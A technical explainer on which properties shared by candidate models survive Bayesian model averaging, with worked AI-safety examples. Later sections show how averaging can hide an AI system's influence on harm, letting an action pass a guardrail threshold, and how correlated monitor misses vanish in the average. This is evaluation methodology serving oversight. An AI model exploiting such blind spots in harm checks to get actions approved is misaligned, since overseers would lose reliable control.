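# Properties that hold in every candidate model but fail under Bayesian model averaging

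## Candidate models, posterior weights and the averaged belief

Bayesian model averaging is a statistical method for making predictions when several models of a system are plausible and nobody knows which is right. It weights each model by the probability that the model is right, then takes the weighted average of the models' predictions. This average is itself a probability distribution, but it can lack a property that all the models have.

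For example, an AI system manages a computer network and can install a software patch. The harm to avoid is an outage, which has a 10% chance of happening without the patch. Two models of the network are equally plausible. In the conflict model, the patch clashes with other software and raises the chance of an outage to 15%. In the repair model, it fixes a fault and lowers the chance to 5%. The average is 10%, the same as without the patch. Installing the patch therefore changes the risk in both models but has no effect in their average. Other shared properties also hold in the average. For instance, the chance of an outage is below 20% in both models and in their average. A geometric condition, convexity, guarantees that any shared property that meets it also holds in the average.

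### How data move the weights

A candidate model is one complete probabilistic account of the system, with its own probability for every outcome. Before any data arrive, each candidate $M_i$ has a prior probability $P(M_i)$. Once data $D$ are in, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior weight:

$$w_i = P(M_i \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid M_i)\,P(M_i)}{\sum_j P(D \mid M_j)\,P(M_j)}$$

The factor $P(D \mid M_i)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under model $M_i$. The denominator only makes the weights sum to one. So a model gains weight when the observed data are more probable under it than under its rivals, however improbable the data are in absolute terms.

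Two candidate models describe how often an AI system causes harm. In both, deployments cause harm independently of one another, with probability 0.001 each in the low-rate model and 0.1 in the high-rate model. The prior weights are equal. Engineers then run twenty test deployments and see no harm. The probability of this result is 0.999²⁰, or about 0.98, under the low-rate model and 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, under the high-rate model. The posterior weights are therefore 0.98/(0.98 + 0.12) ≈ 0.89 for the low-rate model and 0.11 for the high-rate model. If the twenty-first deployment causes harm, the high-rate model's weight rises from 0.11 to 0.93, because harm is a hundred times more probable under that model.

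With the weights in hand, the averaged belief is

$$P = \sum_i w_i P_i$$

where $P_i$ is the probability distribution of candidate model $M_i$ given the data. The formula applies to every event, including events that consist of many smaller ones, such as "no harm in the next hundred deployments". Statisticians also call the result the mixture or, for future events, the posterior predictive.

The standard account of the method is a tutorial by Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), *Bayesian model averaging*. They criticized the habit of searching for the best model and then proceeding as if it had generated the data. Doing so ignores the uncertainty in the choice of model, which leads to over-confident inferences and to decisions that are riskier than they look.

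One of the tutorial's examples, which Sroka, Lee and colleagues (2006) retell in *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging*, shows how large that uncertainty can be. The task is to predict survival using data from a clinical trial of 312 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. A conventional stepwise search selects a model with six predictors. That model has the highest posterior weight of all the candidates, but the weight is only 17%. A model that other statisticians had published for the same data has 5%. Models in which edema (swelling from fluid) affects survival have a combined weight of 84%, so the averaged belief about the size of edema's effect puts a probability of 16% on exactly zero and spreads the rest over other values. No single candidate has a belief of that shape, because each one either includes edema or leaves it out.

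It is less clear whether averaging helped in that example. On patients held back from the fitting, it identified those at risk about 6% more effectively than the stepwise model. But a discussant, in a comment printed with Hoeting and colleagues' tutorial, worked out error margins for one of the comparisons and called the result "hardly a rousing victory". Of the patients whom averaging placed in the high-risk group, 81% (±5 points) died, compared with 75% (±6 points) of those whom the stepwise method placed there.

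The weights in the formula are naturally read as doubt about which model is right, not as a description of a world that is 50% one model and 50% another. Much of what follows depends on this reading. Laskey (2013) observes in *The Bounded Bayesian* that an agent would hold a mixture if she believed that one of the models was correct and was unsure which, though someone might also adopt the mixture without taking any of the models literally. Minka (2002) makes a similar point in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, where he calls the method "soft model selection".

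On this reading, the blending is also temporary. Laskey proves that if one of finitely many candidates is correct and has positive prior weight, the mixture's forecasts eventually agree with that model's forecasts, with probability one. An incorrect model can keep some weight forever, but only if its forecasts come to match the correct ones. The condition that the true model is a candidate with positive prior weight is called realizability. Bayes' rule does not guarantee this condition, and if it fails, the weights still sum to one and still look like probabilities that each model is correct.

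### The full mixture and the single averaged rate

"The average" of two models can mean the average of their harm rates or the average of their predictions, and people easily confuse the two. With equal weights on the low-rate and high-rate models, before any testing, the chance of harm in the next deployment is (0.001 + 0.1)/2 = 0.0505. Treating this number as the system's known harm rate gives the right answer for a single deployment, but over a hundred deployments it gives an answer that doesn't follow from either model or from the averaging formula.

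The full mixture averages the two models' probabilities for the whole run. In the low-rate model, the chance of at least one harm in a hundred deployments is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, about 9.5%. In the high-rate model it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, practically 100%. With equal weights, the average is about 55%. The shortcut averages the rates first, then treats the hundred deployments as independent draws at 0.0505, which gives 1 − 0.9495¹⁰⁰, about 99%.

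| Over 100 deployments, equal weights | Full mixture | Single rate of 0.0505 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm in the first deployment | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| Expected number of harms | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Chance of at least one harm | 55% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more harms | 27% | 3% |

The two columns differ because all hundred deployments share one unknown rate. The system is either nearly safe throughout or dangerous throughout, so under the full mixture the harms are bunched together. The single rate treats the deployments as independent. It is not a cautious simplification, because although it overstates the chance of at least one harm, it makes a long run of harms look about nine times less likely than it is. Sroka and colleagues give the variance of a mixture as the average of the models' own variances (here about 4.5) plus the variance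 of their means (here about 24.5). Most of the uncertainty about the number of harms therefore comes from not knowing which model is right, and the single rate gives too small a standard deviation because it leaves this out.

Treating the average of 0.0505 as a known rate also blocks learning. After twenty harmless deployments, the chance of harm in the next one is about 1.2% under the full mixture, since most of the weight has moved to the low-rate model. With the rate fixed at 0.0505, the estimate would stay at 5.05% even after a thousand harmless deployments.

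Machine learning papers illustrate the same distinction with coins. In *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021), one agent believes that a coin lands heads with probability 2/3 on each independent toss. Another believes that the coin either always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails, with probability 1/3. Both give tails on the next toss a probability of 1/3, so no test of single predictions can distinguish them. But the first agent gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1/59,049, while the second gives it 1/3. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) uses a similar pair of coins to argue that the quality of decisions depends on the quality of joint predictions, which cover several outcomes together. In its comparison of benchmark learning systems, performance differed clearly once the test covered ten outcomes jointly.

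The averaged belief $P = \sum_i w_i P_i$ is the full mixture. For a single event, however, it gives only one probability, which can be the same whether it comes from a known rate or from two models that disagree sharply.

### Observing an action and setting it

In the network case, the chance of an outage "given that someone installs the patch" is ambiguous. It could mean the chance of an outage after an observer sees somebody install the patch, or the chance if the AI system installed it. These can differ, because seeing an action can be evidence about which model is right.

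*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the difference with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so anyone who sees the expert reach for box 1 can correctly infer that the prize is there. Now suppose that a program has learned a model of these episodes and uses it to act, without being told where the prize is. It picks a box at random, and the pick happens to be box 1. If it treats its own choice as evidence, as it would the expert's, it concludes that the prize must be in box 1. It would have concluded the same about box 2 if it had picked that one. *Shaking the foundations* calls this a self-delusion, since the correct probability of a prize is still 1/2.

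The remedy is to treat the program's own action as an intervention. The notation do(a) means that the action takes the value a from outside the system, for reasons that have nothing to do with which model is right. In terms of candidate models, with $H$ for harm:

$$\text{observing:}\quad P(H \mid a) = \sum_i P(M_i \mid a, D)\,P_i(H \mid a)$$

$$\text{setting:}\quad P(H \mid do(a)) = \sum_i w_i\,P_i(H \mid do(a))$$

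When an observer sees the action, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability of that action under the model, then rescales the weights. The intervention do(a) omits this factor, so the weights do not change.

Suppose an engineer inspects the network before deciding whether to install the patch. She installs it 20% of the time if the conflict model is right and 80% of the time if the repair model is right. Somebody who sees her install it should shift the weights from 0.5 each to 0.2 for the conflict model and 0.8 for the repair model, which puts the chance of an outage at 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 5% = 7%. This is three percentage points below the 10% for a network without the patch, which makes the patch look protective, but the difference comes from the engineer's knowledge. If the AI system installs the patch without that knowledge, the weights remain equal and the chance of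 an outage is 10%.

The effects of the action are ordinary evidence again. If the AI system installs the patch and an outage follows, the weight of the conflict model rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because an outage is three times as probable under that model as under the repair model. Ortega and colleagues say that one cannot learn from one's own actions, only from their effects. They also warn that the calculation depends on the causal order. If somebody had filled the boxes after the choice and in response to it, choosing box 1 would settle where the prize was. This problem doesn't arise for the network, because whether the patch conflicts with other software was already a fact before anybody installed it.

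### Influence on harm

An action's influence on harm is the difference between the probability of harm under do(a) and the probability under a baseline, such as abstaining. One can state it in percentage points or as excess log-odds, which is the log-odds of harm under the action minus the log-odds under the baseline. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. In the conflict model, the patch raises the probability of an outage from 10% to 15%, an increase of 5 percentage points, or about 0.46 in excess log-odds.

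*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies the log-odds version to a proposed AI system that estimates a Bayesian posterior over causal models of the world. A guardrail withholds the system's answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, relative to abstaining, by more than a set threshold. The proposal handles interventions in the way just described. Adding do() to a question about a released prediction may change beliefs about the future but not about the past, and which causal model is correct counts as a fact about the past.

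One can compute influence on harm within each candidate model or from the averaged belief. For the patch, the conflict model gives plus 5 points, the repair model gives minus 5, and the averaged belief gives zero. There are three views about what to do with such a result. One is to trust the averaged belief, on the grounds that it already weighs every candidate by its plausibility and that a decision needs nothing more. Another is to keep a single summary but combine the models by some rule other than the weighted arithmetic average, so that the summary retains what they all share. The third is to keep the models separate and check an action against several of them, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) do in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* when they look for a plausible theory under which the action is dangerous.

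## Which shared properties survive averaging

In the network example, the 20% ceiling on the chance of an outage survives averaging, but the patch's effect on that chance does not. This is because the set of distributions with the first property differs in shape from the set with the second.

### The convexity test

Let $S$ be the set of probability distributions that have a given property. The property is convex if, for any $P$ and $Q$ in $S$ and any weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the average $\lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$ is also in $S$. Geometrically, $S$ contains the line segment between any two of its members.

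A property survives every finite average exactly when it is convex. One direction is immediate, because an average of two models is a finite average. For the other direction, take $n$ models that share a convex property, set the last one aside and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i P_i = w_n P_n + (1-w_n)\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{w_i}{1-w_n}\,P_i$$

The sum on the right is an average of $n-1$ models. If that sum has the property, the whole expression is an average of two distributions that have it, so the whole expression has it too. Convexity proves the result for two models, and repeating this step extends it to any finite number.

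"Below 20%" survives averaging because any weighted average of numbers below 0.2 is also below 0.2. "The patch changes the risk" can fail because it holds for effects above or below zero, but not at zero. The conflict model gives an effect of plus 5 points and the repair model gives minus 5, so equal weights give an average effect of zero. Weights of 0.6 on the conflict model and 0.4 on the repair model give plus 1 point, and the property still holds. A property that isn't convex can therefore fail under some weights and hold under others. "Raises the risk" and "lowers the risk" are each convex, but "changes the risk" is not, because it allows either.

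| Survives every finite average | Can fail in an average |
|---|---|
| An upper or lower bound on an event's probability | Independence |
| A bound on harm given one fixed action | Dependence |
| A ranking of actions by expected value, under one utility function | The Markov property (the forecast depends only on the present state) |
| Exchangeability (the order of outcomes does not affect their probability) | Certainty about what will happen |
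| A falling incident rate | A single peak |
| Finite expected harm | A constant or rising incident rate |

With infinitely many models, convexity is not enough. Suppose that model $k$, for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, has weight $2^{-k}$ and an expected harm of $2^k$ hours of outage. The weights sum to one, and expected harm is finite in every model. Finite expected harm is also convex. Yet the expected harm in the full average is

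$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k}\cdot 2^{k} = 1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots = \infty$$

Model 20 has about one millionth of the total weight but adds as much to the sum as model 1, which has half. Cutting the list off after $n$ models and rescaling the weights gives an expected harm of roughly $n$ hours, so the result depends on the cutoff. A shared upper bound prevents this. If expected harm is at most 10 hours in every model, so is the weighted sum, however many models there are. Probabilities already have such a bound, since none exceeds 1.

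### Bounds, rankings and exchangeability

The probability of any event $A$ in the averaged belief is $\sum_i w_i P_i(A)$. If every $P_i(A)$ is at most $c$, the sum is at most $c\sum_i w_i = c$. The same argument works for lower bounds, so the averaged probability always lies between the lowest and highest $P_i(A)$.

If every candidate model satisfies the same bound on the risk of harm from a fixed action, the averaged model satisfies it too. Under do(a), the model weights don't change, so the bound carries over. Observing the action changes the weights, but they still sum to one, so the bound still holds.

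Comparing two actions takes more care. Suppose that action $a$ has a higher expected utility than action $b$ in every model. Then

$$\sum_i w_i\,\big(E_i[U \mid do(a)] - E_i[U \mid do(b)]\big) > 0$$

because every term is positive, and $a$ ranks above $b$ in the average too. The argument needs the same utility function $U$ in every model. If each model came with its own, an average of the probabilities and an average of the utilities would together pair one model's probabilities with another's utilities, and the ranking could reverse.

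The argument also requires the same weights for both actions, which is guaranteed when we intervene but not when we only observe. Suppose that a different patch raises the chance of an outage from 1% to 2% on a lightly loaded network and from 20% to 30% on a heavily loaded one, and that both loads are equally plausible. Engineers who know the load install the patch 90% of the time on a light network and 10% of the time on a heavy one. An observer who doesn't know the load will expect an outage in 4.8% of cases with the patch and 18.1% without it, although the patch raises the risk in both models. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Under do(), the figures are 16% with the patch and 10.5% without it, so the patch raises the average risk, as it does in both models.

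A sequence of outcomes is exchangeable if reordering it leaves its probability unchanged, so "harm, safe, safe" is as probable as "safe, safe, harm". Averaging preserves this property (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *De Finetti theorem*). Each model gives the two orderings the same probability, so the weighted average does too.

### Independence and dependence

Deployments of the AI system are independent in both the low-rate model (harm with probability 0.001) and the high-rate model (0.1), but not in their average. With equal weights, the chance of harm in both of the next two deployments is (0.001² + 0.1²)/2, about 0.0050. If the deployments were independent, it would be 0.0505², about 0.0026. Harm in one deployment raises the chance of harm in the next from about 5% to about 10%, because the first harm is evidence for the high-rate model.

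What remains is exchangeability. The theorem of the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, which Lauritzen (1984), in *Extreme Point Models in Statistics*, takes as his starting point, gives the exact relation between the two. If an infinite sequence of yes-or-no outcomes is exchangeable, there is exactly one way to write it as a mixture of independent trials:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^{\,s}(1-\theta)^{\,n-s}\,\mu(d\theta), \qquad s = x_1+\dots+x_n$$

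Distributions in which trials are independent and share one fixed harm rate are the extreme points of the set of exchangeable distributions, meaning that none of them is an average of two other members of the set. Averaging two such models with different rates therefore destroys independence whenever both weights are positive.

De Finetti's theorem requires an infinite sequence. Two draws without replacement from a bag holding one red and one white ball are exchangeable, but red on the first draw rules out red on the second. No mixture of independent, identically distributed trials can produce this pattern, because in such a mixture, seeing an outcome never makes it less likely on the next trial.

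A record of one system will not show the dependence in the averaged belief. If the low-rate model is right, harms occur independently at a rate of 0.001, however long the system is observed. Lauritzen points out that even an infinite record yields only one long-run frequency. It cannot show whether any other frequency was possible.

Dependence can also disappear under averaging. Suppose that two monitors check an AI system's outputs, and each misses half of the bad ones. In one model, they always miss the same outputs. In the other, exactly one of them misses each bad output. With equal weights on the models, "both miss", "only the first misses", "only the second misses" and "neither misses" each have probability 1/4, so the monitors are independent in the average even though they are dependent in both models. The average gives each bad output a 75% chance of being caught, but together the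 monitors catch either half of the bad outputs or all of them, depending on which model is true.

### Total covariance

The law of total covariance combines these cases in one formula. The covariance of two quantities $X$ and $Y$ measures how far they tend to be high or low together, and they are uncorrelated when it is zero. Let $\mu_i$ and $\nu_i$ be the expected values of $X$ and $Y$ in model $M_i$, and let $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\nu$ be the weighted averages of those values. Then

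$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y) = \sum_i w_i\operatorname{Cov}_i(X,Y) + \sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)(\nu_i-\bar\nu)$$

The first term on the right side averages the covariances within the models. The second term adds covariance when models with a higher expected value of $X$ also have a higher (or lower) expected value of $Y$. For the monitors, the covariances within the models are +0.25 and −0.25, which cancel, and the second term is zero because $X$ and $Y$ each have the same expected value in both models.

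If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated in every model, only the second sum remains. Uncorrelatedness therefore survives exactly when the models' expected values of $X$ and $Y$ are themselves uncorrelated, using the posterior weights. For two models, the sum simplifies to

$$w_1 w_2\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)(\nu_1-\nu_2)$$

which is zero only if the models agree on the expected value of $X$ or agree on that of $Y$. Three or more models can also cancel by luck. For example, with equal weights and expected values (1, 4), (2, 2) and (3, 4), the sum is zero. But new data would shift the weights and usually upset the cancellation. To survive every choice of weights, all the models must agree on the expected value of $X$, or all of them on that of $Y$.

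For example, two safeguards might fail independently in each of two models, with probability 0.01 each if the design is sound and 0.30 each if it is flawed. With equal weights on the models, each safeguard fails with probability 0.155. Multiplying these averages gives a 2.4% chance that both fail, but the correct figure is (0.01² + 0.30²)/2, or about 4.5%. The gap of 2.1 points is the covariance from the formula. An engineer who multiplies the averages because the failures are independent in each model understates the risk by almost half. Multiplying would be correct if the flaw affected only one safeguard, because the models would then agree about the other.

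For yes-or-no events like these, being uncorrelated is equivalent to being independent, but for other quantities, zero covariance in the average doesn't guarantee independence.

### The model's identity as a hidden common cause

The extra dependence looks like the effect of a common cause. Whether the design is sound affects both safeguards, so someone who does not know if it is sound will treat a failure of one as a warning about the other. Saeed, Panigrahi and Uhler (2020) represent this idea with a graph in *Causal Structure Discovery from Distributions Arising from Mixtures of DAGs*.

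A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, represents variables as points and direct causal effects as arrows, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Missing arrows imply independences. Saeed and colleagues place the candidate graphs side by side and add one point for the model's identity, with an arrow to each variable whose distribution, given its direct causes, differs between the models. They prove that $A$ and $B$ are independent given $C$ in the mixture if no route in this combined graph can carry dependence between them given $C$.

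The reason is short. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are independent given $C$ in every model. In the mixture,

$$P(a,b \mid c) = \sum_i P(M_i \mid c)\,P_i(a \mid c)\,P_i(b \mid c)$$

If $P_i(a \mid c)$ is the same in every model, it moves outside the sum, leaving the product $P(a \mid c)\,P(b \mid c)$. This condition means that once $C$ is known, $A$ carries no information about which model is right. The same holds with $A$ and $B$ exchanged.

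Independence can also survive by coincidence. In an example by Saeed and colleagues, $X_1$ causes $X_2$ in one model, $X_4$ causes $X_3$ in the other, and every variable follows a normal distribution. $X_2$ and $X_3$ remain independent after averaging, even though the model's identity has arrows to both, because $X_2$ has variance 2 in both models and so, on its own, carries no information about which model is right. Changing that variance to 2.001 in one model is enough to make them dependent. Saeed and colleagues conclude that such coincidences are rare, so one should expect averaging to break the independence when the models differ about both variables.

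*Causal Structure Discovery from Distributions Arising from Mixtures of DAGs* also examines learning a causal graph from mixed data. The FCI algorithm, a standard method that allows for hidden variables, finds a union of the candidate graphs, provided that the graphs are compatible in a certain ordering and that no coincidental independences occur. Two-headed arrows in the union mark variables whose mechanism differs between models. The paper tests this on the activity of ten genes in two groups of ovarian cancer patients, one of 93 and one of 168, without giving the algorithm the group labels. Earlier studies had linked the gene with the most two-headed arrows, BIRC3, to the disease. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since it concerns one gene out of ten and relies on earlier literature.

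*Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) also uses two-headed arrows for the dependence that hidden common causes create. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) reports simulations with 100 observations of 20 variables, with each observation generated by one of two equally likely graphs. A method that searched for a single graph could not describe the data, but a method that grouped the observations while learning a graph for each group did almost as well as when it was given the group labels.

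These studies concern populations in which different members follow different models, with each patient belonging to one group or the other. In Bayesian model averaging, a single unknown model governs all the data about one system. The formulas for one observation are identical in both settings, and picturing a hidden common cause is useful in both. But a mixed population remains mixed when more patients are added. For one system, the two-headed arrow represents the observer's ignorance of which model is correct, and collecting data can remove that ignorance.

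### The Markov property

A process has the Markov property if the forecast of its next state depends only on its present state. Two models of a server that is either up or down each day both have this property. The server keeps yesterday's state with probability 0.9 in the sticky model and 0.1 in the switching model. The two models have equal weight before any data are observed.

Suppose the server is up today. If it was also up yesterday, the sticky model's weight rises to 0.9, and the chance that the server is up tomorrow is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it was down yesterday, the sticky model's weight falls to 0.1, and the chance is 0.18. The averaged forecasts differ even though today's state is the same, because yesterday's state is evidence about which model is right.

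Partial exchangeability survives when Markov chains are averaged. A process is partially exchangeable if any two histories with the same starting state and the same number of each kind of transition are equally probable. In *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, Diaconis and Freedman (1980) showed that a process that keeps returning to its starting state is partially exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of Markov chains. So the averaged forecast may depend on the starting state and on all the transition counts, as *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) explains, but not on the order of the transitions.

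The condition about returning is necessary. *On mixtures of distributions of Markov chains* (Fortini, Ladelli and colleagues, 2002) gives an example with states 0, 1 and 2. The process follows either 0, 1, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 1, 0, with probability 1/2 each, then moves to 2 and stays there. Both histories contain the same transitions, so the process is partially exchangeable. But any Markov chain that can follow either path can also move from 0 to 2 at the first step. This process never does, so no mixture of Markov chains can reproduce it.

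The theorem is also useful in research on transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) includes a family of synthetic tasks in which each sequence comes from a Markov chain with its own unknown transition probabilities. Given those probabilities, a predictor would need only the last symbol, but without them a Bayesian predictor must also use the earlier symbols.

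### Certainty and single peaks

Averaging can turn certain predictions into an uncertain one. If one model gives an outage probability 1 and another gives it probability 0, their equal-weight average is 50%. If both models give the outage probability 1, the average is also 1, because averaging preserves a lower bound that all the models share, in this case "at least 1".

The average of several single-peaked distributions can have more than one peak. Suppose two models forecast the length of an outage with normal distributions, one centered on 2 hours and the other on 10, each with a standard deviation of one hour. With equal weights, the average has peaks at about 2 and 10 hours. Its mean is 6 hours, where the density is roughly 1,500 times lower than at the peaks. Reporting only the mean would give a duration that is very improbable under both models.

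The average has two peaks only if the centers are far enough apart. Let the two centers be a distance $d$ apart, with a common standard deviation $\sigma$. A normal density curves upward at points more than $\sigma$ from its center and downward at closer points. The midpoint is $d/2$ from both centers, so with equal weights the average has a dip there if $d > 2\sigma$ and a single peak otherwise.

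### A constant rate that appears to fall

In reliability engineering, the failure rate is the chance of failure per unit of time for something that has not failed yet. *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000; first published in 1963) examined air conditioning failures in a fleet of jet airplanes. In the pooled data, the rate appeared to fall over time. When analyzed separately, each airplane had a constant rate, but the rates differed across airplanes.

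The same thing happens when the doubt concerns a single AI system. Suppose that incidents occur at a constant rate of 0.01 a month in one model and 0.20 a month in the other, with equal weights. The probability of $t$ months without an incident is $e^{-0.01t}$ in the low-rate model and $e^{-0.20t}$ in the high-rate model. Bayes' rule uses these as likelihoods, so the averaged rate after $t$ incident-free months is

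$$h(t) = \frac{0.01\,e^{-0.01t} + 0.20\,e^{-0.20t}}{e^{-0.01t} + e^{-0.20t}}$$

| Months without an incident | Weight of the high-rate model | Averaged rate per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.105 |
| 6 | 24% | 0.056 |
| 12 | 9% | 0.028 |
| 24 | 1% | 0.012 |
| 36 | 0.1% | 0.010 |

The averaged rate falls by almost 90% in two years because the high-rate model loses weight, although the system gets no safer in either model. Barlow (1985), in *A Bayes Explanation of an Apparent Failure Rate Paradox*, shows that the averaged rate decreases for any prior over constant rates and argues that this is reasonable for a Bayesian. Rodrigues and Wechsler (1993), in *A discrete Bayes explanation of a failure-rate paradox*, reach the same conclusion for discrete time. For example, with fixed monthly probabilities of 0.01 and 0.20, the averaged probability after 24 months is 0.011.

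For a fleet, the explanation doesn't require beliefs. *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials* (Mi, 1998) shows that the low-rate group makes up a growing share of the survivors over time. Of 1,000 systems split equally between the two rates, about 393 low-rate and 4 high-rate systems would remain without an incident after 24 months.

As a forecast for the next month, 0.012 is correct given the two models and the prior weights. It would be a mistake to treat the falling curve as evidence that the system is improving, or to credit a maintenance program for it. The size of the fall has a simple formula. Let $\lambda_i(t)$ be the rate in model $M_i$, possibly changing over time. Surviving a short interval $dt$ multiplies each model's weight by $1-\lambda_i\,dt$, and rescaling divides it by $1-h\,dt$. Each weight therefore changes at the rate $-w_i(\lambda_i-h)$,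 which gives

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{d\lambda_i}{dt} - \sum_i w_i(\lambda_i-h)^2$$

The subtracted term is the variance of the rates across the models. It is zero only when every model with positive weight has the same rate, so if the rates are constant but differ among these models, the averaged rate must fall.

The averaged rate can fall even when the system is becoming more dangerous in every model. If both rates rise by 0.001 each month, after two years they will have gone from 0.01 to 0.034 and from 0.20 to 0.224. The weights move exactly as in the table, because the gap between the rates is unchanged. After 24 incident-free months, the averaged rate is about 0.036, down from 0.105. An evaluator with only the averaged curve would see the risk fall by two-thirds, even though the rate rose in both models.

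If the failure rate falls in every model, the averaged rate also falls, because both parts of the formula push it down. In *Extreme Points of the Class of Discrete Decreasing Failure Rate Life Distributions*, Langberg, León and colleagues prove the corresponding result in discrete time, that distributions with falling failure rates form a convex class.

### When data settle the question

In the incident-rate example, waiting is enough to settle which model is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues state general conditions under which the weight of the true model converges to 1 with probability 1. The conditions are that the candidates form a finite or countable list, each candidate gives the observed data a different distribution, the observations are independent draws from the true distribution, and the true model has positive prior weight.

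The speed at which the true model gains weight depends on how differently the models predict the data. On average, each observation raises the log-odds of the true model against a rival by the relative entropy between them, which is the expected logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For deployments with harm rates of 0.001 and 0.1, this is about 0.10 per deployment if the low rate is true and 0.37 if the high rate is true. Starting from equal weights, reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the true model therefore takes around 70 deployments in the first case and 19 in the second.

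If a model has weight $w$, the averaged probability of any event is within $1-w$ of that model's probability. When $w$ is close to 1, properties such as independence therefore hold again approximately, but not exactly while other models have any weight. A low-weight model can still matter if it gives harm a high probability. After 24 incident-free months at constant rates, the high-rate model has a weight of 1% but accounts for about a sixth of the averaged rate.

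If none of the candidates is the true model, their weights may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two equally weighted models that are biased by the same amount in opposite directions. Suppose the probability of heads is 0.6 in one model and 0.4 in the other. Each head multiplies the odds of the 0.6 model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so twelve more heads than tails gives that model over 99% of the weight. With a fair coin, the difference between the number of heads and tails will repeatedly exceed any limit in both directions, so each wrong model comes arbitrarily close to full weight infinitely often. A high weight at one moment therefore doesn't prove that a model is right.

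Data also cannot separate models that agree on everything observed, because each observation multiplies their weights by the same factor and leaves the odds between them unchanged. Bengio and colleagues describe a case that matters for AI safety. In one model, a variable marks whether harm has occurred, and in another it marks whether the recording system has registered harm. While the recording system works, the two models predict identical data, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. If the system fails, the data come from the faulty record and tend to favor the wrong model.

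Causal questions often have this form. *Consistent DAG Selection for Bayesian Causal Discovery under Model Misspecification* (2025) explains that observational data generally identify a causal graph only up to a class of graphs that can produce the same distribution. Suppose a server has heavy traffic on half of all days and errors on half of all days, and has both or neither on 90% of days. Either heavy traffic causes errors or errors cause heavy traffic, for instance because failed requests get sent again. Both models fit every observed day equally well. But if an engineer forces the traffic to be heavy, the chance of errors is 90% if traffic causes errors and 50% if errors cause traffic. With equal weights the average is 70%, and further observation won't change it, though an experiment would separate the models.

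The patch can pose the same problem. Both models give a 10% chance of an outage without it. If they also make the same predictions about everything else on an unpatched network, records of its normal operation won't change their weights. Learning which model is right requires testing compatibility, inspecting the software, or installing the patch.

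## How averaging changes an AI system's apparent influence on harm

Until there is enough data to tell which model is right, an evaluator may have to judge an AI system's actions using only the averaged belief. The system's apparent influence on harm can be much smaller in the average than in the candidate models, and it can have the wrong sign if the evaluator treats the system's choices as evidence. The examples below use invented numbers and give their two models equal weights unless stated otherwise.

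### Opposite effects cancel

Suppose that an AI system can act or abstain. In model A, acting raises the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.3. In model B, acting lowers it from 0.3 to 0.1. If the models have equal weight, the averaged probability of harm is 0.2 whether or not the system acts, so the effects cancel, as they did for the patch.

To see how much influence an average can hide, let $p_i$ be the probability of harm in model $M_i$ if the system abstains and $q_i$ the probability if it acts. The influence in the averaged belief is $\sum_i w_i(q_i-p_i)$, and by the triangle inequality

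$$\Big|\sum_i w_i(q_i-p_i)\Big| \;\le\; \sum_i w_i\,|q_i-p_i|$$

The right side is the mean absolute influence, which ignores the direction of each model's effect. It is 0.2 in the example, while the left side is zero. The two sides are equal only if no two models with positive weight have effects in opposite directions. Averaging can therefore hide influence, but it never exaggerates influence measured in percentage points under do(a).

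Let $U$ be the weighted sum of the increases in risk and $L$ the weighted sum of the decreases. The averaged influence has size $|U-L|$ and the mean absolute influence is $U+L$, so averaging reduces the apparent influence by twice the smaller of $U$ and $L$. In the example, $U$ and $L$ are both 0.1, so averaging reduces it from 0.2 to 0.

Cancellation can matter even when the weights are uneven. With weight $w$ on model A, the averaged influence is $0.4w-0.2$. A check that blocks any action raising the averaged risk by 5 percentage points or more would allow this action whenever model A's weight is below 62.5%, even though the action raises the risk by 20 points in that model. The averaged figure is still a correct forecast of harm from one action, given the weights, but it doesn't measure how strongly the outcome depends on what the AI system does.

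### A large effect on the odds can look small

If the evaluator measures influence in excess log-odds, averaging can understate it even when the models agree on its direction and size. Suppose two equally weighted models put the probability of harm without the action at 0.1 and 0.9, and the action multiplies the odds of harm by 9 in both. In the first model, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1, so the probability rises to 0.5. In the second, the odds rise from 9 to 81, so the probability rises to about 0.988. The averaged probability rises from 0.5 to 0.744, which raises the odds from 1 to about 2.9. The excess log-odds are 2.20 in each model but only 1.07 when calculated from the averaged probabilities.

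Averaging shrinks the effect more when the models' baselines are further apart. In each row of this table, the action multiplies the odds of harm by 9 in both models.

| Harm without the action | Harm with the action | Averaged harm, without and with | Rise in averaged odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.9 | 9 times |
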